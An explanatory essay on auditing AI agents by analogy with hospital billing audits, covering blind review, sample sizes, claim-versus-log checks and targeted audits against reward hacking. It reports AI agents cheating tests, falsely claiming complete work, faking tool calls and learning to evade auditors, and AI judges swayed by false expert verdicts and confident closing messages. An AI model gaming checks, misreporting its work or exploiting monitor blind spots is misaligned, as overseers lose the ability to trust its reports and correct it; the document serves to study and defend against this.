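Capable agents can also respond directly to a rule, much as a manager does. When the instructions in Vaid's experiments said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, without further training and before seeing any teammate's work. Some may have taken the instruction as permission, much as medical coding rules let a hospital choose the better-paid of two valid diagnoses.

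The effects of payment and training also differ in how long they last. South Carolina's hospitals changed how they coded newborns within about a year of a new price list, and could presumably have changed back as quickly if the old prices had returned. A model keeps the habits that scored well in training even when it is used for work that nobody scores. New instructions may suppress some of those habits, but correcting the score has no effect until the developer retrains the model.

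## What should those who monitor AI agents copy from hospital auditing?

Blinded recoding is the most useful practice to copy. Auditors would review an agent's work without seeing the agent's own report, just as hospital auditors recode records without seeing the hospital's codes. Doing this on a random sample of finished work measures how often an agent neglects something, but it doesn't make the agent stop. Experiments from October 2026 suggest that to stop it, developers should focus their audits on the tasks where cheating is rewarded most, and penalize cheating instead of only withdrawing the reward.

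Six checks carry over from hospitals:

| Step | Hospital precedent | With an AI agent | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| List what the score leaves out, and measure it before deployment | By 1985 it was too late to ask patients from 1981 how they had managed at home | Measure the same things in work by staff or by the previous agent | Nobody can list everything |
| Review a random sample blind | Clerks taped over the hospital's codes | Hide the agent's report and any earlier verdict | The reviewer may be unreliable even when blind |
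| Test which way errors lean | 61.7% of wrong DRGs favored the hospital | Count false statements that overstate the work and those that understate it | Honest mistakes may not split evenly |
| Compare claimed work with traces of work | Anemia codes rose without more transfusions | Check the report against the log of commands | Opening a file is not the same as reading it properly |
| Follow outcomes after handover | Researchers counted deaths for 180 days from admission | Count failures for 90 days from the start of the task | It is slow, and other changes interfere |
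| Look for clustering at thresholds | Discharges peaked on the "magic day" | Plot sizes, times and scores near every limit | It works only where a rule has a cutoff |

### A coding agent, before it starts

Suppose an online shop gives a coding agent 2,000 bugs to fix each month and accepts a fix if the software's tests pass. The shop also tells the agent to search for other parts of the program that use the code it changed, because a repair to the checkout page can break refunds. The tests don't check whether the agent did this search, and the agent skips it in 3 percent of tasks, or 60 a month.

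Before the agent starts, the shop should list what the tests leave out, which might include the search, whether a bug comes back within 90 days, and how long another programmer needs to understand the change. It should then measure these things in several hundred fixes by its own staff. Without that baseline, nobody will know later whether a rate of 3 percent is worse than before. Someone should also rate each bug's difficulty before the agent sees it, for the same reason that RAND and UCLA used charts instead of claims to measure how sick patients were. Otherwise, if the agent gets the harder bugs, its work will look worse than the staff's even if it is just as careful.

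A good score on tests an agent can see is a poor substitute for this list. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built other AI agents from written requirements and a few practice cases. Eleven of the systems built from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the practice cases but averaged 9.9 on cases the builders had not seen, even though the written requirements covered everything in those hidden cases. One builder had written its program around the two practice cases, and the program failed on every other request.

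### What the reviewer should not see

AI reviewers, like human ones, may accept a verdict they have already seen, even when they can run the code and inspect the results themselves. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, told four AI judges, in one false sentence, that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached a confident verdict. The sentence overturned up to 40 percent of the judges' correct verdicts. In one case a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, as instructed, and failed the agent anyway. The two Claude models usually investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert.

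The monitoring team should therefore keep the judge from seeing labels from first-pass checks, as well as the agent's own report. A false verdict had roughly half as much effect when Brown and colleagues placed it inside the agent's transcript rather than in an official-looking note, so the agent's own claims may mislead a judge less than such a note does.

A reviewer checking whether an AI agent issued a refund needs to look in the database rather than at a conversation about the refund. Hiding the agent's own report from the reviewer is not enough. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that AI judges reviewing customer-service agents took confident closing language as a sign of success. Removing the closing message, or everything the agent wrote, didn't make the judges reliable. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no combination of judge and instructions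 scored above 0.65.

AI judges also tend to favor agents built on models from their own family. *AgentLens* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same work by agents built on the two models. In 18 percent of comparisons, each judge preferred the agent from its own family, and in 5 percent, each preferred the other's. The shop could use an AI reviewer from a different company and have a person check what it flags. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a closer look at 15 suspected overclaims by coding agents confirmed 13 and overturned two. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* describes sending every suspicious case to a second, independent review and leaving a case as unknown if the evidence is missing.

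### How many tasks to review

If the agent skips the search in 3 percent of tasks, the chance that 100 random reviews include at least one such task is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 95%

That is enough to discover the problem but not to measure it. If the 100 reviews turn up exactly three cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent. To estimate it to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, the shop needs

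1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.01² ≈ 1,100 reviews

Comparing the agent with its predecessor takes even more reviews. If the skipping rate has risen from 2 to 3 percent, the shop needs about 3,800 reviews of each agent's work for an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise.

These figures assume a perfect reviewer. One who notices only 80 percent of skipped searches needs about 124 reviews, instead of 100, for the same chance of finding one. False alarms do more damage when the problem is rare. If that reviewer also wrongly flags 2 percent of the tasks in which the agent did search, the apparent rate is

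0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.02 = 4.3%

and almost half of the flagged tasks are innocent. A shop that can afford only 100 reviews a month should spend some of the effort on checking the flags.

### Do the errors favor the agent?

Once reviewers have found false statements in an agent's reports, they can check, as hospital auditors do, whether the errors mostly lean in one direction. Wang and colleagues compared 61 final reports with the builders' own records and found that the records contradicted nine, all of which claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. If honest mistakes were equally likely to overstate and understate the work, the chance that all nine would overstate it would be 1 in 512.

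Assuming an even split is harder to defend for agents than for hospitals, where studies from before PPS had shown roughly balanced errors. An agent may have few occasions to understate its work by mistake. Classifying whole reports can also hide errors in opposite directions. One of the nine reports made the agent look worse by falsely stating that two tasks had scored zero in every round, when one of them had scored 36 and 22. The same report also left out four tasks that had deteriorated. Reviewers should count individual statements, and they could get a baseline from reports that have no effect on any score.

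False reports are common in ordinary use too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent. They also examined a separate set of claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them. Of the claims they could classify, 69 percent overstated success. That figure probably exaggerates how often false claims overstate success, because users have more reason to challenge those claims than ones that understate it.

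### Claims and traces

The skipped search should be missing from the agent's log. A program can check all 2,000 tasks and flag any in which the agent reported checking every use of the changed code but the log contains no search. The shop then needs random reviews mainly to test that program and to find problems that don't show up as missing steps in the log. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a similar check for agents that claim the tests pass without having run any.

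Comparing agents' reports with their logs has already revealed omissions that tests for cheating tend to miss. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service. All the files fitted in the models' working memory. Even though the researchers counted a file as read if a single line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap.

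Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 percent of them, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8 percent, but their users knew that someone still had to check the files. Falsely claiming a full review is closer to early discharge than to upcoding, since the agent stops too soon and the user bears the consequences. These rates come from five demanding scenarios and are not estimates for everyday work. The researchers designed those scenarios because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior.

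To find omissions, a reviewer needs to know what the agent should have done, and the agent's own plan can help. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares each session's plan, report and log of actions. If the plan includes a search that the log doesn't, the reviewer can start there. The plan won't help if it never included the search, which is another reason to write the list of unscored outcomes in advance.

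Yang and colleagues automated the comparison by having a model check each claim in a report against the log. Their detector scored 93 percent on a measure that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight. The same model scored about 13 points lower when they simply asked it to find false claims.

Traces can mislead as well. The shop's agent could run the search and ignore the results, just as Smyth's agents could touch a file without reading most of it. An agent might also tamper with the log. Smyth and colleagues cite METR, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The shop should keep the log on a system the agent can't write to.

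### After the handover

Some failures show up only when people use the work. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that it had fixed a program's missing database tables. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction for creating a table. A test at handover would have caught this, but damage to a rarely used refund page might go unnoticed for weeks.

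The shop should count failures over a fixed period starting on the day it assigned the bug, because the agent decides when to declare the bug fixed. It should also track the tasks where the agent skipped the search separately. Suppose 5 percent of fixes normally cause trouble within 90 days, and skipping the search doubles that to 10 percent. The monthly total would rise from 100 troublesome fixes to 103, while chance alone commonly moves it by about 10 in either direction. Over a year, the 720 tasks with a skipped search should produce about 72 failures instead of 36, which is much easier to detect. This assumes that those tasks were otherwise like the rest. If the agent skips the search mainly on easy bugs, the comparison will understate the harm.

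It may also help if the recipient can check the work on arrival. In Advani's data, agents falsely claimed success in 45 percent of their failures on airline tasks and 47 percent on retail tasks, but in only 3 percent on telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result. The "magic day" spike was likewise smaller for patients whom new staff would examine on arrival. Only one of the three settings had such a customer, so something else about telecom tasks could explain the difference.

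### Just under the limit

Suppose a programmer at the shop reads every change longer than 200 lines. If the agent makes about 40 changes in each ten-line band from 150 to 189 lines but 130 in the band from 190 to 199, about 90 of those 130 look as though the agent deliberately kept them under the limit. That could be harmless, because programmers often recommend splitting up a large change. A plot of these counts can't show which 90 they are, so the reviewers should read a sample from that band.

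The shop can also remove the cutoff, as Einav and colleagues proposed for long-term care hospitals. If the chance of a review rises gradually with the length of the change, the agent gains little by cutting a few lines.

### Which audits stop cheating?

After measuring the problem, an agent's developer must still decide what to do about it. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this question using two small language models, a 4-billion-parameter model that solved programming problems and a 3-billion-parameter model that solved arithmetic puzzles. A weak verifier checked every answer, but the models could pass it by cheating, for example by changing the puzzle's target number. A strong verifier ran the real tests or checked the answer against the original puzzle. The models already cheated in about a quarter of their answers before Li and colleagues trained them for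 40 more steps. The strong verifier was allowed to check only about a third of the programming answers that had passed the weak one, and 28 percent of the puzzle answers.

The training method compares answers with each other. The model writes a group of 16 answers to each programming problem, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. How strongly it reinforces a successful cheat therefore depends on how many other answers in the group pass. If k of 16 answers pass, each passing answer gets a push of

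√(15 × (16 − k) / (16k))

This is 3.75 for a cheat that is the only pass and 0.56 for one among 12 passes. Li and colleagues' targeted audits therefore checked whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passes, until the budget ran out. Random audits used the same penalty and the same budget rule. On the programming problems, the results were:

| Audit | Answers that cheated in the last ten steps |
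|---|---|
| None (one run) | 53.4% |
| Random single answers (three runs) | 45.6–55.8% |
| Random groups (three runs) | 36.3–51.7% |
| Targeted groups (three runs) | 0.0–0.2% |

Targeted audits also needed about half as many strong checks, because the budget was a share of the passing answers and shrank as cheating disappeared. The difference in cheating persisted on new problems. Models trained with random group audits cheated in 49 to 62 percent of answers, and the other models in 0.3 percent or less. On the puzzles, a single run with random groups ended at 50.1 percent cheating, compared with 0.1 percent for targeted audits.

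Targeted audits work only if they check enough answers. When the strong verifier could check only a tenth of the passing programming answers, cheating stayed above 40 percent, but checking a fifth was enough to curb it. At the lower rate, a much heavier penalty worked for about 15 steps before cheating began to return. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) likewise conclude in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that coverage and the strength of the correction limit how well audits work.

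Random audits can still be useful in training. Li and colleagues also tried a method that checks random groups and scales up each correction to make up for the groups it didn't check. It greatly reduced cheating in both settings, but the model's accuracy on new puzzles was 8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with targeted audits. Checking every passing answer gave about the same accuracy as targeting, so the loss seems to have come from the noise in the scaled-up corrections.

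### A refund or a penalty?

The choice of correction mattered as much as the choice of answers to check. A passing program earned 3.5 points and a failing one 0.5. Take a group with four cheats and twelve honest failures:

| If the strong verifier catches all four cheats | Reward for a cheat | Cheat compared with group average | Honest failure compared with group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.5 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
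| Reward withdrawn | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty | −2.5 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

Withdrawing the reward for a caught cheat gives every answer in the group the same score, so the model learns nothing from being caught. A penalty pushes the model away from cheating exactly as hard as the reward would have pushed it toward cheating. Li and colleagues compared the two in single runs that checked the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step. Late in training, the cheating rate was 46.4 percent when they withdrew the reward and 0.04 percent when they imposed the penalty. Even when they checked every passing answer, withdrawing the reward left between 1.4 and 21.1 percent cheating in three runs, while the penalty left none.

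Withdrawing the reward from a model caught cheating is much like taking back the overpayment for a false code, which leaves a hospital no worse off than if it had coded honestly. The comparison is closest when no answer in the group is correct. If some are correct, a cheating answer that loses its reward scores below the group's average, and training makes such answers less likely. A hospital that loses its payment for an unnecessary admission also loses the money it spent on that admission, but a cheating model has no such expense, so its developer has to add a penalty.

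Li and colleagues tested two tasks, using models far smaller than those in commercial agents. They trained the models for 40 steps, starting after cheating had appeared, and did not test whether the cheating returned later. Several comparisons rest on one run. They assumed that the strong verifier is reliable, and both of theirs could be run on everything. A developer whose strong verifier is a tired programmer with an hour per task has a harder problem, because the programmer can make mistakes and can't check everything.

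### Random samples to measure, targeted audits to suppress

Random reviews are still worth recommending, even though random audits did so badly in these experiments, because they serve a different purpose from targeted ones. A random sample gives every task the same chance of review, so its error rate is a fair estimate of the agent's. In the first five steps of Li and colleagues' programming runs, 55 to 63 percent of the targeted checks found a cheat, compared with 44 to 46 percent of the random ones. Taking the targeted figure for the overall rate among passing answers would have overstated it by 10 to 17 percentage points. The recovery auditors' 37 percent overpayment rate isn't a fair estimate of the overall rate either, because it also comes from targeted reviews.

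Targeted audits changed behavior because they corrected the answers that training would otherwise have reinforced most. The shop's closest equivalent would be to review sudden successes on bugs that most attempts fail to fix. But the shop doesn't train the agent, so these reviews can only stop bad fixes before they reach customers. The shop can also refuse any fix without a logged search, and it can report what it finds to the developer, who can change the training.

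### Could training against audits teach evasion?

A model that loses reward whenever an auditor catches it cheating can avoid the penalty by stopping or by cheating in ways the auditor doesn't recognize. Li and colleagues warn that training would push a model toward any blind spots in the strong verifier. Their own results can't entirely rule this out, because they used the same verifier to audit the model and to count its cheating. Hospitals had a similar option, since recoding doesn't catch anything that the chart supports.

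Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained an auditor against a model that was rewarded for escaping detection, to prepare it for evasion. They then used the auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious answers while training another model. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the rate of gaming on programming tasks rose from 3.8 percent to 56.9 percent under ordinary training, but only to 18.4 percent with the auditor. A separate AI model classified the answers, which makes the result more convincing, although the figures would not include a cheat that fooled both the auditor and the classifier.

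The objection is a good reason to keep two audits separate, not to give up on penalties. A developer can train against one audit and use the other only for measurement, with different reviewers and methods. The second audit's results should not affect the reward. The developer also should not routinely pick the version of the model that does best on it, because that too favors versions that evade the audit, though more slowly. The RAND-UCLA researchers did not have to arrange this separation, because hospitals had written the charts before anyone asked for them, and nothing the researchers found could change what Medicare had paid for those patients.
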